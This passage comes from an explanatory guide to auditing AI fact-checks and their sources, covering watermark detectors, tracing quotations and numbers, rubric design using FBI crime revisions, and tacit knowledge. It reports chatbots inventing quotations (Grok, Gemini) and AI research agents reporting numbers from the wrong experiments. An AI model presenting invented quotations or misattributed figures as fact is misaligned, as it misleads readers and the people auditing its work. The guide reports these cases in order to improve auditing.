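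Images often have no record of where they came from. Many cameras and programs never write one, and editing a picture or uploading it to social media often removes the information stored with it.

### Watermarks

SynthID, Google's watermark, avoids this problem because it is part of the picture or sound itself. When an AI tool generates an image, SynthID changes the pixels in a pattern that people can't see but a detector can find. In audio, it alters the sound wave in a way that people can't hear.

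*We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a public version of Google's detector on 7 October 2026. The detector also covers tools from OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow, according to International Business Times' *Google Launches SynthID Detector Worldwide*. Google says that more than 180 billion images and videos carry the mark the detector looks for. A positive result is strong evidence that one of these companies' tools made or edited the file, but it doesn't show whether the whole scene was invented or a real photograph was retouched with AI.

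Positive results can also be wrong. Full Fact found five pictures posted by British politicians that the public tool classified as "made or edited with Google AI", although the politicians or their staff insisted they had not used AI. For one of these, a photograph of supporters in a car park, the more detailed version of the tool that newsrooms use reported high confidence and highlighted the trees in the background. Full Fact calls the five results likely rather than certain false positives because it can't rule out that a phone made a small automatic edit. Google then updated the detector, which now returns "Unsure" for all five. After the update, Full Fact found another flagged picture whose owner denied using AI.

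Google replied that people who use the detector without prior suspicion will get more false positives. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose the detector finds 90% of marked images and wrongly flags one in 1,000 unmarked images. Both figures are invented, since neither Google nor Full Fact gave a rate.

| 10,000 images | Marked images found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
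| Routine photographs, 10 of them marked | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Suspicious images, 2,000 of them marked | 1,800 | 8 | 99.6% |

An auditor who scans every picture in a large collection should therefore treat a flag as a reason to ask the five questions. If a picture already has signs with garbled text and no traceable photographer, a flag makes it almost certain that someone used AI.

An image with no SynthID watermark may still be AI-generated, because the tool that made it may not use SynthID (Meta's and Microsoft's tools don't) or someone may have damaged the mark. The Indian Express' *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own* reports that Reuters tested Meta's separate watermark on 40 images from Meta's own generator. Meta's detector recognised all 40 originals but failed on 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. The auditor should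 find the largest, least edited copy before running any detector.

Full Fact's second study of 2026 gives a rough idea of how often watermarks are available. It covers 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation from January 2025 to March 2026. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) describes watermarks as the strongest evidence of origin, but only 36 of the 112 cases (32%) had them, so the checkers had to rely on other evidence for the rest.

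Given that 32% figure, a missing mark is only weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose an auditor thinks a picture is as likely to be AI-generated as not. If a detector finds a mark in 32% of AI-generated pictures and never in real ones, finding no mark lowers the probability that the picture is AI-generated from 50% to 0.68 / (0.68 + 1), or about 40%.

The figure could easily differ in another collection. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* describes its 112 items as a snapshot, and they include false statements by chatbots, which an image watermark can't mark. Watermark coverage will probably grow. The EU's AI Act requires companies to make AI output identifiable by software, according to *Google rolls out public AI detection tool as watermarking race heats up* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have also announced watermarks for text, though both warn that editing the wording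 weakens them.

"AI-generated" and "false" are different labels. In 18 of the 112 cases in the same collection, Full Fact judged that the item was only narrowly inaccurate and did not leave people with a substantially false or misleading understanding.

### Quotations

A quotation involves two claims: that the person said the words, and that the words are true. The auditor first works out which of them the machine judged. To check the first, the auditor follows the quotation back to a recording or transcript:

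1. Search for the exact words with the speaker's name, then for a short distinctive part of them, because translations and paraphrases vary. (When checking an event it is better to avoid a claim's own phrases, but here the aim is to find the copies and follow them back.)
2. Go back through the reports to the earliest one that names an occasion, such as a speech, an interview or a post.
3. Get the full recording or official transcript from whoever produced it, for example the broadcaster or the parliament. A short clip that someone else cut isn't enough.
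4. Compare the wording and mark anything that someone left out, changed or translated.
5. Read or listen to what came before and after, including the question that the speaker was answering.

To test for missing context, the auditor writes one sentence on what the speaker asserted in the full passage and another on what a reader would understand from the quotation alone. If the two sentences would get different labels, the cut changed the meaning. Suppose a mayor said, "The city will close the maternity ward in June unless the grant arrives," and a post quotes only the first nine words. The quoted words are exact, but the post presents a conditional warning as a decision. The missing context may also be the question the speaker was answering, as it was when a model misread Paul Ryan's remark about Miller Brewing.

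A recording does not always confirm a quotation, because recordings can be faked. Full Fact has checked viral videos that use AI to make Bill Gates and Elon Musk appear to predict a billion deaths from water shortages. The five questions apply to recordings of speeches as well as to videos of protests.

Sometimes an auditor can't find an original. In Full Fact's chatbot test, Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the claim that City of York Council had published statements calling recent flag displays divisive in strong terms, including that some people perceived them as "racist, exclusionary and rooted in imperialist history". Councils keep public records of what they publish, so an auditor can search the council's website and ask its press office. If neither has a record of the statement, that is good evidence that it doesn't exist. Finding no record of a remark at a private dinner is much weaker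 evidence, so the better label there is "not enough evidence".

A correct answer can also contain an invented quotation. Asked whether Keir Starmer had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK, Grok correctly said no, but falsely added that Mamdani had said the country had "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact published its article, Grok dropped the quotation but denied that Mamdani was the mayor of New York. An auditor who scored only the label would have marked both answers correct. Auditors should therefore trace the quotations in a machine's justification as well as those in the claim.

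### Numbers

Numbers are harder to trace than quotations because the same value can occur in many places by coincidence. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in research papers written by AI agents, programs that run experiments and report the results. The agents' complete result files were public, so the researchers could look for the origin of every number.

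The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, they could trace 158 to the right result, leaving 53 unsupported. In 47 of those 53 cases, the value was in the agent's files but belonged to something else, such as a different experiment or statistic. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error, and another took a figure from a line recording how long a step had taken. The other six numbers had no source in the files, but they were not necessarily invented, since an agent can calculate a value without saving it. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were wrongly sourced.

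Checking whether a value appeared anywhere in the files was almost useless for finding wrongly sourced or unsourced numbers. The check accepted 87% of them in one sample and 95% in another.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' strict test also compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label each matching value in the files:

score = shared words / √(distinct words in both × words around the number in the paper)

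If eight relevant words surround the number, six label the value in the file, and three appear in both groups, there are 11 distinct words. The score is 3 / √(11 × 8) = 0.32, which is above the pass mark of 0.12. If the groups have 12 and eight words and share only one, there are 19 distinct words, the score is 1 / √(19 × 12) = 0.07, and the number fails.

The program then repeats the scoring with up to ten nearby values as decoys. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The program certifies the original number only if it scores higher than every decoy, which guards against a wrong value that happens to fit. In one paper, a result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify the result, and the human label was "wrong source".

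On papers the researchers had set aside for the final test, 95% of the numbers the strict test certified were traceable (precision), but it certified only 34% of the traceable numbers (recall). The table shows approximate results for 100 numbers, of which about 66 are traceable.

| Test | Accepted | Wrongly accepted | Not accepted | Traceable but not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same value anywhere | 96 | 30 | 4 | 0 |
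| Strict test | 24 | 1 | 76 | 43 |

With the simple test, an auditor would have only four numbers left to check but would miss 30 of the 34 bad ones. The strict test lets through about one bad number and leaves 76 for people to check. It saves only about a quarter of the work, but the auditor can mostly rely on the numbers it passes. Failing the strict test isn't enough to label a number "unsupported", because 43 of the 76 that fail are traceable.

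The auditor can loosen the test to reduce human checking further. The researchers' broadest setting had 89% precision and 55% recall, so it would accept about 41 of the 100 numbers, four or five of them wrongly. Compared with the strict test, this saves 17 human checks but lets through three or four more bad numbers. That may be acceptable for a minor table but too risky for the figure on which a verdict depends.

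A language model can help decide the order of the remaining checks. Given the paper's text and the three best-matching entries, Claude Opus 5.5 labelled about 95% of the traceable numbers as traceable, but also 19 of the 53 untraceable ones. The strict test accepted seven of those 53. Of the numbers that failed the strict test but that the model labelled traceable, 80% were in fact traceable. A person could therefore start with the numbers that both rejected, since those are more likely to be untraceable.

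The 95% depends on a small sample. The strict test certified 29 numbers in the final papers, and 27 were traceable, so the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 99%. Across all the labelled papers, 78 of 85 certified numbers (92%) were traceable. Two of the researchers did the labelling and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89. The kappa was 0.75 before one of them revised four labels that broke the written rules.

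These rates won't carry over to public claims, which rarely come with a complete set of files, but the same mistake is easy to make. Suppose a post says that unemployment in a city is 6.2% and cites an official report. The auditor finds 6.2% in the report, but as the rate for young people in the whole region. To catch this, the auditor writes down what the figure measures in the source, along with its group, place, period and unit, and compares each with the claim. The auditor can also use decoys by hand, by searching the report for nearby numbers. If 6.1% and 6.3% also appear, finding 6.2% is very weak evidence that the report supports the claim.

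## Writing the checks down as a rubric

Two auditors can trace the same sources and still choose different labels, because each decides privately whether a figure is recent enough or a document close enough to the claim. A rubric puts those decisions in writing by listing the questions an auditor has to answer, the permitted answers, and a rule that turns the answers into a label. If two auditors then disagree, they can find the question they answered differently.

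### Existing rubrics for judging sources

Intelligence services have long graded reports with the Admiralty code. It combines a letter for the source, from A (completely reliable) to F (impossible to judge), with a number for the information, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 6 (impossible to judge). *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* (Irwin and Mandel, 2019) reviews studies of how people use it. Users interpreted grades such as "usually reliable" differently, and they tended to pair a good letter with a good number, as if both measured the same thing. Irwin and Mandel argue that scales like this hide subjective judgement instead of guiding it.

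Many university libraries teach the CRAAP test, a checklist for judging websites on currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. The Stanford researchers who studied lateral reading object that a reader can complete such a checklist without leaving the site, and so ends up grading things the site's owner controls, such as the date, the references and the "About" page. Minimumwage.com could do well on all of these. The objection is mainly to how people answer the questions. "Who is behind this site?", for example, is a good item if the instructions require an answer from outside the site.

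*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a 1-to-5 scale to score 3,996 citations of web pages by chatbots and search tools on eight items: relevance, factual accuracy, neutrality, freshness, author, ownership, reputation and layout. Two graduate students graded 45 pages by hand, and the researchers used those grades to set up a language model that graded the rest.

The factual accuracy item is hard to score for some pages because it combines two questions. A page scores 5 if its claims are verifiable and cited, and 1 if it contains false or harmful claims. A page of true statements without citations has no obvious score.

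The model's overall average differed from the students' by 0.20 points, but its freshness score was off by 0.91. Jin and colleagues write that the error stayed within 0.5 on every item, but their own figures exceed that for freshness, relevance (0.56) and ownership (0.54). They measured these errors on the same 45 pages they had used to set up the model, so errors on new pages are probably larger.

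### From a check to an item

Each rubric item should cover one thing that a second auditor could check, such as whether the publisher has released a later version of the source. "Is the source reliable and up to date?" is a poor item because a source can be one without the other, and "reliable" is an opinion. Each item also needs an example close to the boundary between two answers, where auditors will disagree, and a note of the evidence behind the answer.

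The rubric below turns the source and provenance checks into nine items. At the top of the form, the auditor copies the claim and sets a cut-off date, the last day on which evidence counts. Items 1 and 2 are about the claim, and the auditor answers the other seven for each piece of evidence.

| Item | Answers | Example at the boundary | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the claim name the quantity it is about? | Yes / No | "Police recorded more robberies": Yes. "Violence rose": No | Each published measure the words could mean |
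| 2. Does the claim name what it compares that quantity with? | Yes / No | "Higher than in 2021": Yes. "Rose in 2022": No | Each comparison the context allows |
| 3. Did you open the place where the evidence first appeared? | Yes / No | An agency's own table: Yes. A newspaper chart of the agency's data: No | Title, date and page |
| 4. Has anyone outside the publisher documented that it faked or distorted such evidence? | Yes / No | A court finding of invented data: Yes. An opponent who calls the data fake: No | The outside source |
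| 5. Does the publisher present the evidence as a measure of this quantity, place and period? | Yes / No | An annual figure whose survey starts a few months early: Yes. A rate for young people, in a claim about everyone: No | The publisher's definition and any gap |
| 6. Is this the latest version published by the cut-off date? | Yes / No | An edition that the publisher revised before the cut-off: No | Every version, with its figures |
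| 7. Does the publisher warn against using the evidence this way? | Yes / No | "Not comparable to other years": Yes, even if the publisher makes the comparison elsewhere. "These are estimates": No | The exact warning |
| 8. Does it have the same origin as evidence already counted? | Yes / No | A rewritten news story: Yes. A second eyewitness: No | Where each piece began |
| 9. What does the evidence do to the claim? | Supports / Contradicts / Neither | A change smaller than the figure's own latest revision: Neither | The figures and the calculation |

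The auditor then works out the label:

1. List every reading of the claim that items 1 and 2 leave open, and judge each separately.
2. Count a piece of evidence only if the answers to items 3, 5 and 6 are Yes and the answers to items 4, 7 and 8 are No.
3. Label the reading "supported" or "refuted" if the counted evidence points only one way, and "conflicting evidence" if it points both ways. If nothing counts, or nothing points either way, the label is "not enough evidence". An original record, such as a dataset or a full recording, is enough by itself, but a witness's account needs a second one from a separate origin.
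4. If every reading has the same label, give the claim that label. Otherwise mark the claim "contested" and list the label for each reading.

Item 8 stops a copy of the first witness's account from counting as the second.

### Whether violent crime rose in 2022

Two federal agencies measure violent crime in different ways, which complicates checking a claim such as "Violent crime rose in the United States in 2022." The FBI compiles murders, rapes, robberies and aggravated assaults that police departments report to it. The Bureau of Justice Statistics surveys households about crimes they experienced, including those that nobody reported to police. Its survey can't count murders, but it does count simple assaults, which involve no weapon or serious injury.

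| Measure and date of publication | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Change from 2021 | Change from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, October 2023 | | 377.6 | 369.8 | −2.1% | |
| FBI, September 2024 | 386.3 | 360.9 | 377.1 | +4.5% | −2.4% |
| FBI, August 2026 | 389.2 | 370.6 | 389.5 | +5.1% | +0.1% |
| Victim survey, September 2023 | 16.4 | 16.5 | 23.5 | +42% | +43% |

The FBI rates are per 100,000 people, and the survey rates are per 1,000 people aged 12 or over. Some of the FBI rates are calculated from other published figures.

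The FBI's *UCR Summary of Crime in the Nation, 2022* put the number of violent crimes 1.7% below 2021. A year later, its *UCR Summary of Crime in the Nation, 2023* (2024) noted that the FBI had updated the 2022 rate. FactCheck.org's *Crime Stats Still Show a Decline Since 2020* (2024) confirms that the revision turned the fall into a rise. Donald Trump's campaign, which had been arguing that crime was up, said the revision proved him right.

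Most of the reversal came from the change to the 2021 count. The FBI lowered its count for 2021 by about 56,000 offences and raised its count for 2022 by about 24,000. RealClearInvestigations (2024), which drew attention to the revision, reported that there were 80,029 more violent crimes in 2022 than in 2021. But the revised counts in AllSides' *FBI quietly revised 2022 crime data to show violent offenses rose* (2024) are 1,197,930 for 2021 and 1,256,671 for 2022, a difference of 58,741. The 80,029 figure is almost exactly the sum of the two revisions, so it measures how much the estimates changed rather than how much crime rose.

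The 2021 figure is a weak baseline in any edition. That year the FBI required police departments to use a new reporting system, and many, including those in New York and Los Angeles, had not yet switched. The crime analyst Jeff Asher argues that everyone should ignore the 2021 estimates, which covered about 65% of the population at first and 74% after later reports came in. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) now says in a footnote that the 2021 estimates "are not comparable to other yearly estimates".

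Comparing 2022 with 2020 avoids this problem but still doesn't show a rise in police-recorded crime. FactCheck.org correctly wrote in October 2024 that the 2022 figures were below those for 2020, but in the August 2026 edition the two rates are practically equal.

The survey shows a large and statistically significant increase from either year. Thompson and Tapp (2023) explain in *Criminal Victimization, 2022* that interviewers ask about the previous six months and that crimes are counted in the year of the interview. The 2022 figure therefore covers crimes from July 2021 to November 2022. If the interviews were spread evenly over the year, about 29% of the months they covered were in 2021.

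One possible reason for the gap between the two measures is that victims went to the police less often. Rosenfeld and Lauritsen (2023), in *Did Violent Crime Go Up or Down?*, point out that the share of serious violent crimes reported to police fell from 52% to 48% in the survey. Lohr (2023), in *Crime Statistics 2022*, notes that this drop is not statistically significant. The drop also can't fully explain the gap, because the survey's rate of serious violence that victims said the police knew about rose from 2.9 to 4.7 per 1,000. An auditor therefore can't treat one measure as a distorted version of the other and discard it.

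### Where two auditors part

Suppose two auditors had tested an early draft of the rubric on this claim, comparing 2022 with 2021. Items 5, 6 and 7 were vaguer in this draft, and it had no cut-off date or boundary examples. The auditors agree that the claim doesn't name a measure or a comparison, that they have opened the original documents, and that nobody has documented any faking. (Trump has called the FBI's figures fake, but FactCheck.org's experts knew of no evidence of political interference.) They give these answers to the other questions:

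| Question in the draft | FBI: auditor A | FBI: auditor B | Survey: auditor A | Survey: auditor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence fit the claim? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is the figure up to date? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the comparison reliable? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| What does it do to the claim? | Contradicts | Supports | Supports | Supports |
| Label for this measure | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Supported | Not enough evidence |

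Auditor A reaches "refuted" on one measure and "supported" on the other, so A marks the claim as contested. Auditor B excludes both pieces of evidence and labels the claim "not enough evidence".

A and B gave the same answer to "Is the figure up to date?" but used different editions to check it. A used the October 2023 edition, because the claim dates from November 2023, and B used the August 2026 edition. This difference appears only in their notes on the evidence. The final rubric sets a cut-off date so that auditors no longer have to choose an edition, and item 6 now refers to a version that either auditor can look up.

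On "Does the evidence fit the claim?", B rejected the survey because it includes part of 2021 and leaves out murders. That standard would rule out the survey for every claim about a single year. Under the repaired item 5, the auditor judges fit by what the publisher presents the figure as measuring, and records the mismatch as a gap. Auditors could use a stricter standard if they have a good reason, as long as both use the same one.

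The question "Is the comparison reliable?" invites an opinion. A answered Yes because the FBI had published the change from 2021 to 2022, while B answered No because of the footnote. The repaired item 7 covers only whether a warning exists, and its boundary example is a publisher that warns against a comparison and makes it anyway. The FBI did something close to this in its first edition, which described participation in 2021 as too low for trend analyses, then reported a trend from 2021 using estimates that the FBI had improved in the meantime. An auditor could doubt that the warning still applied to those estimates, but the 2026 footnote leaves no such doubt.

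With the repaired items and a cut-off of 1 October 2026, both auditors should reach the same result:

- FBI figures, compared with 2021: not enough evidence, because of the warning.
- FBI figures, compared with 2020: not enough evidence. The rates differ by 0.3, while the FBI's estimate for 2022 alone moved by 12.4 between the last two editions in the table.
- Victim survey, compared with either year: supported.

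The claim is therefore contested, and the dispute is over which measure to use. A machine label of "supported" or "not enough evidence" is defensible, but "refuted" is not. Rosenfeld and Lauritsen came to a similar conclusion before the revision, when the two measures still showed opposite trends: nobody could say with confidence whether violent crime other than homicide had gone up or down.

A claim only about murder would avoid the dispute over measures, but not the problem with the 2021 figure. The Marshall Project (2023) notes that police learn of almost all murders, and the survey doesn't cover them.

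### Adding up the answers or letting one decide

Some rubrics add up the item scores, so high scores on some items can offset a low score on another. On SourceBench's plain average of eight items, a page that scores 1 for factual accuracy and 5 for everything else gets 36 / 8 = 4.5 out of 5. That may be acceptable for a study of how useful cited pages are to readers. It would be a serious mistake in an audit, where a high score for layout shouldn't offset a false statement.

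The same problem would affect the crime claim. The FBI's comparison with 2021 passes five of the six tests in step 2 and fails only on the publisher's warning. If the rule allowed one failure, the auditor would count the comparison and label that reading "supported".

Rejecting evidence that fails a single item has the opposite weakness, because each item is another chance to reject good evidence by mistake. If an auditor wrongly fails good evidence 5% of the time on each of six items, and the mistakes are independent, only 0.95⁶ ≈ 74% of it passes. As a result, more claims get labelled "not enough evidence".

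In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of rubric items can change a language model's judgments. In their main test, the model judged security reports in which they had planted the errors, so they knew which reports were correct. A report passed only if the model answered Yes to every item. With six hand-written items, the model passed about 96% of the correct reports. With twelve items written by another model, it passed about 4%, mostly because those items required things the task had never called for, such as advice on how to fix a problem. Using a different judge model changed these figures by only a few points.

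The rule for combining answers mattered almost as much. With one set of model-written items, allowing one "No" answer raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%, with the wording unchanged. But this rule also passes every bad report that fails only one item.

A sensible compromise is to let a single rubric item exclude evidence only when failing that item makes the evidence useless. Figures for the wrong quantity are useless however good the other answers are. Failure to find the original document is a weaker reason to discard evidence, and an auditor could require a second source instead. Whenever a single item excludes a piece of evidence, a second auditor should recheck that answer, because a mistake there can change the label.

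### What each item contributes

Asgari and colleagues also worked out how much each item contributes to the verdicts. If several items fail the same report, they share the responsibility equally:

share for each failed item = 1 / number of items that failed the report

The share counts as credit if the report is bad and as blame if it is correct. The share is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The worked example has four items, A to D, and five reports.

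| Report | Correct? | Items that failed it | Share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A | 1 |
| 2 | No | A, B | 1/2 |
| 3 | No | B, C, D | 1/3 |
| 4 | Yes | D | 1 (blame) |
| 5 | Yes | None | |

A has 1.5 points of credit and is the only item that catches report 1, so deleting it would let an error through. D has a third of a point of credit and a full point of blame. Deleting it would let the correct report 4 pass without letting any more errors through. Either B or C could also be deleted without changing any verdict, but the shares need recalculating after each deletion, since an item that looked redundant may now be the only one that catches an error.

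Asking a model to improve a rubric can make it worse. When Claude models revised rubrics over several rounds, they deleted 186 items. Of these, 78 had each been the only item to catch some bad report, and only two had ever failed a correct one. In one case, revising the hand-written rubric cut the share of correct reports that passed from 97% to 6%. Models did much better when people guided them with labelled examples. After a model had seen 36 reports with the right verdicts, its revised rubric passed more than 80% of the correct reports, up from 5.6%.

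All the judges in the study were Claude models, and its main test used synthetic reports, so the percentages may not carry over to human auditors. People may also apply a list less literally than the models did, as a second test hints. It used answers that human annotators had judged faithful to their sources. The model passed 41% of them when it answered ten items one by one, and 75% when it read the same items as a single paragraph.

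### Piloting the rubric

Before the audit, at least two auditors should separately apply the rubric to the same 40 or so claims, including some contested ones. A pilot of this size will reveal badly worded items but not small differences in agreement. If the auditors agree on 80% of answers, the margin of error is about 12 points.

The pilot should report agreement for each item, because auditors can agree on the final label while giving opposite answers to an item. It should give the counts as well as kappa. Suppose both auditors answer No to item 4 on 38 of 40 claims and disagree on the other two, with each answering Yes once. They agree 95% of the time, yet kappa is slightly below zero because almost every answer is No. The pilot has hardly tested the item, and the two disagreements are more informative than either figure.

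To find items that never change the label, the auditor removes one item at a time and applies the rule again to the stored answers. An item that makes no difference may be redundant, in which case deleting it saves work on every claim, or the pilot may have lacked the cases the item was written for. Item 4 would make no difference in a pilot containing only official statistics, but it would matter if someone cited an invented study. Asgari and colleagues found that their method could not protect an item when there was only one example of the relevant error, and they recommend at least two examples of each rare error. An auditor can add these as known-answer items, such as a superseded figure or a quotation without its condition.

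The known-answer items also show whether auditors have raised agreement by making a question trivial. "Is this the latest version?" takes some searching, and auditors will sometimes miss a revision. They could agree perfectly on "Does the document have a date?", but every edition of the FBI's figures would pass, including the ones it later replaced. If auditors agree more after a question is reworded but catch fewer planted errors, the new question is easier to answer but worse at finding mistakes.

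The reference labels for these items have to come from outside the group that wrote the rubric. In one of Asgari and colleagues' tests, a model wrote its own practice reports, and the judge's verdicts matched the intended ones on at least 71 of 72. The rubric still failed 94% of the correct reports in the main collection, because the model had written the practice reports to the same mistaken standard the rubric used.

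A rubric's measured accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. The rubric that passed only 5.6% of correct reports caught 98.6% of the bad ones, so it would be 89% accurate on a collection in which nine reports in ten were bad. On a balanced collection, it would be 52% accurate, barely better than guessing. A pilot should therefore include plenty of sound evidence and correct labels, and report the rubric's acceptance rate for correct cases separately from its rejection rate for bad ones.

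After revising the wording, the auditors need to test it on new claims, because they will remember what they agreed about the old ones and would probably agree again even if the new wording were no clearer. If they still disagree on an item after two or three revisions, applying it may require a skill that no wording captures.

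## What fact-checkers know but cannot fully write down

Tacit knowledge is skill that a person uses reliably but cannot fully state as rules. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the term in the 1950s, and in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but could not write instructions that would let a stranger do it.

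The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), separated knowledge that people have left unsaid from knowledge they cannot usefully say. Experts leave things unsaid because they want to keep them secret, assume everyone knows them or have never noticed that they rely on them. Someone who asks the right question can get these things written down. Some skills depend on the body. A physicist can write equations for balancing a bicycle, but nobody learns to ride by reading them. Collins thought the hardest knowledge to write down, such as how close to stand to a stranger, belongs to a community. The right distance varies between places and situations, and people learn it by living among others who keep to it.

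A better rubric can include what experts have left unsaid, but it is much less likely to replace a community's shared knowledge, because the community keeps changing that knowledge.

### Where a fact-check depends on unwritten skill

A fact-checker first has to read a claim as its audience would. The model that labeled Paul Ryan's statement about Miller Brewing false did not account for the question he was answering. Anyone can add a rule to a rubric about reading the question, but it is harder to write down what his listeners would have understood by "a US company", because that depends on habits of speech that differ between audiences. Reading a claim this way probably relies on a community's shared knowledge more than any other step does.

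Choosing search terms is easier to explain. The simple rule of leaving out a claim's distinctive phrases would have helped the people who searched for "engineered famine". Experienced checkers also know which office holds which figures. One of Hrckova and colleagues' interviewees named the Polish statistical bureau, the central controller's office and Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency. A newcomer might not think of these, but a one-page directory would solve the problem. Guessing which words a local reporter would have used for an event takes more experience.

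Checkers sometimes suspect a source before they can say why. They can leave the suspicion out of the audit record, use it to decide what to investigate, and record what they find. A second person can then verify the findings without sharing the suspicion. But unreliable sources that raise no suspicion can be missed, because nobody investigates them and nothing unusual appears in the record.

A rubric can require an auditor to record each expert's field, employer and interest in the outcome, but it is hard to write a rule for how much weight each opinion deserves. In the ransom case, only one of the five people PolitiFact consulted was willing to use the word "ransom". Whether that should count as four against one depends on which of them understood the tribunal and which were speaking outside their field. Collins and his colleague Robert Evans used the term "interactional expertise" for the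 ability to talk competently with specialists without being able to do their work. A fact-checker who has covered a subject for years may have gained this ability by talking to its specialists.

An auditor can replace much of the judgement about when to stop searching with a rule, such as stopping after three differently worded searches have produced no new line of evidence. The auditor can test the rule by continuing some searches past that point and counting how often the label changes. The rule will work badly for events that leave few traces online, which an experienced checker would investigate by phone.

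### What fact-checkers say about their own judgement

The fact-checkers Hrckova and colleagues interviewed described verification as an "intuitive process" that comes from long practice, and most said they notice questionable sources "at first sight". None of their five organisations had general guidelines for choosing what to check. They agreed on some informal criteria, such as a claim's effect on society, but estimated that effect by intuition too.

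One interviewee listed the signs he uses to judge a source: a non-existent author, past problems with the source, factuality, distortions, biases, objectivity, use out of context, sentiment and faulty arguments. Two of these would work in a rubric almost as they stand, because an auditor can look up whether the author exists and whether the source has a record of errors. "Objectivity" and "distortions" are much less useful, because an auditor would already need to know how to recognise them. The list suggests that fact-checkers could write down at least part of what they notice at first sight but haven't done so.

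Interviews are weak evidence on this question, because people can't describe to an interviewer a skill they can't explain. People also misreport what they do. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, asked first-year students how often they looked into a source's author, publisher and origin. The average answer was between "sometimes" and "often". On a test given at the same time, only 7% of the students looked beyond the page and reached the right conclusion on at least one of four problems. Professional fact-checkers surely know their own work better than this, but the result is a good reason to watch them work as well as interview them.

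Earlier interviews and ethnographies had described fact-checkers' workflow in detail but left their precise reasoning unclear. To address this, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents and asked each to explain their reasoning on a claim they had recently checked, which should bring out more than general questions would. The interviewees wanted automated tools to show how they reach a verdict, cite specific evidence and point out gaps and uncertainty.

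According to Kekatos and colleagues, the International Fact-Checking Network, which certifies fact-checking organisations, requires them in its code to cite sources in enough detail for readers to replicate their checks. A fact-checker can therefore find an answer by intuition but must defend it with reasons others can test. An audit can require the same, even if nobody can explain how an expert found the decisive document.

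### Four stages without a criterion

Kekatos and colleagues look for written standards of correctness in the nine stages of professional fact-checking. They highlight four stages that lack such a standard and, for each, suggest a branch of logic or computer science that could supply it.

| Stage | What nobody has specified | Possible basis for a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Match | When two differently worded claims are the same claim | Logic that works on ordinary sentences |
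| Construct | When a checkable version is faithful to the original claim | Translation into formal statements with explicit times and quantities |
| Justify | When the evidence is enough to establish the published explanation | Software that outputs its reasoning as a proof |
| Correct | How far new evidence should change a published verdict | Belief revision, the logic of updating beliefs when new information contradicts them |

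Software already performs matching and justification routinely, although neither task has a stated rule for when the result is right. Automated systems mostly lack construction and correction. OpenFactCheck, a set of tools for building automated checkers, can rewrite a claim so that it makes sense on its own, for instance by replacing "he" with a name, but this doesn't settle which period, population or revision of the data to use.

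A missing standard doesn't prove that a skill is tacit, because nobody may have written the standard yet. Kekatos and colleagues evidently think someone could write one, since they name a starting point for each stage. They also say that "none" means none among the 121 works they reviewed, which they collected up to 31 August 2026 without an exhaustive search.

The rubric for the violent-crime claim has items on the quantity, the comparison and the latest version of the data, which cover much of what the term "construct" leaves unstated. They do not settle whether a reader in 2023 would have taken "violent crime" to mean offences recorded by police or everything that victims experienced. The construct stage therefore contains some knowledge that had just not been written down and some that is held by the people who use the words.

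### A test for whether a rubric captures a skill

If novices who use a rubric reach the experts' labels on new claims, someone has successfully specified the skill, at least for claims of that kind. To run the test, an auditor needs three groups to judge the same new claims separately: experts, novices with the rubric and novices without it. Experts disagree with one another too, so the fair target for novices is the experts' own level of agreement:

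share of the gap closed = (agreement of rubric novices with experts − agreement of other novices with experts) / (agreement among experts − agreement of other novices with experts)

Suppose experts agree with one another on 80% of claims, novices without the rubric agree with experts on 50%, and novices with the rubric agree with experts on 71%. The rubric has closed (71 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 70% of the gap. The test requires more claims than a pilot does. With 300 claims, the 71% has a margin of error of about 5 points.

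The remaining 9 points could be tacit knowledge, missing rubric items or carelessness. To find out which, the auditor asks the experts to explain the claims the novices got wrong, adds their reasons to the rubric as new items, and repeats the test with new novices and new claims. If agreement keeps rising, the rubric was missing items that the experts could state. If it stops rising after several rounds even though the novices are applying the items correctly, the rest is probably tacit knowledge, or a habit the experts share that has nothing to do with accuracy.

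Novices can also pass for the wrong reason, for example by calling everything false when most of the test claims are false. The test set therefore needs plenty of true claims, including some from disreputable sources, and some false claims from reputable ones. Written rules also depend on what the reader already knows. Polish journalism students might apply a rubric perfectly to a Polish politician's remark because they understand it as his voters do. The same rubric could fail if students in Nigeria or a language model used it.

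### How well lateral reading can be taught

None of the studies below is a full test, because none had experts judge the same problems as the students. Two studies of lateral reading come fairly close. They taught novices an explicit version of what fact-checkers do, then tested them on new material.

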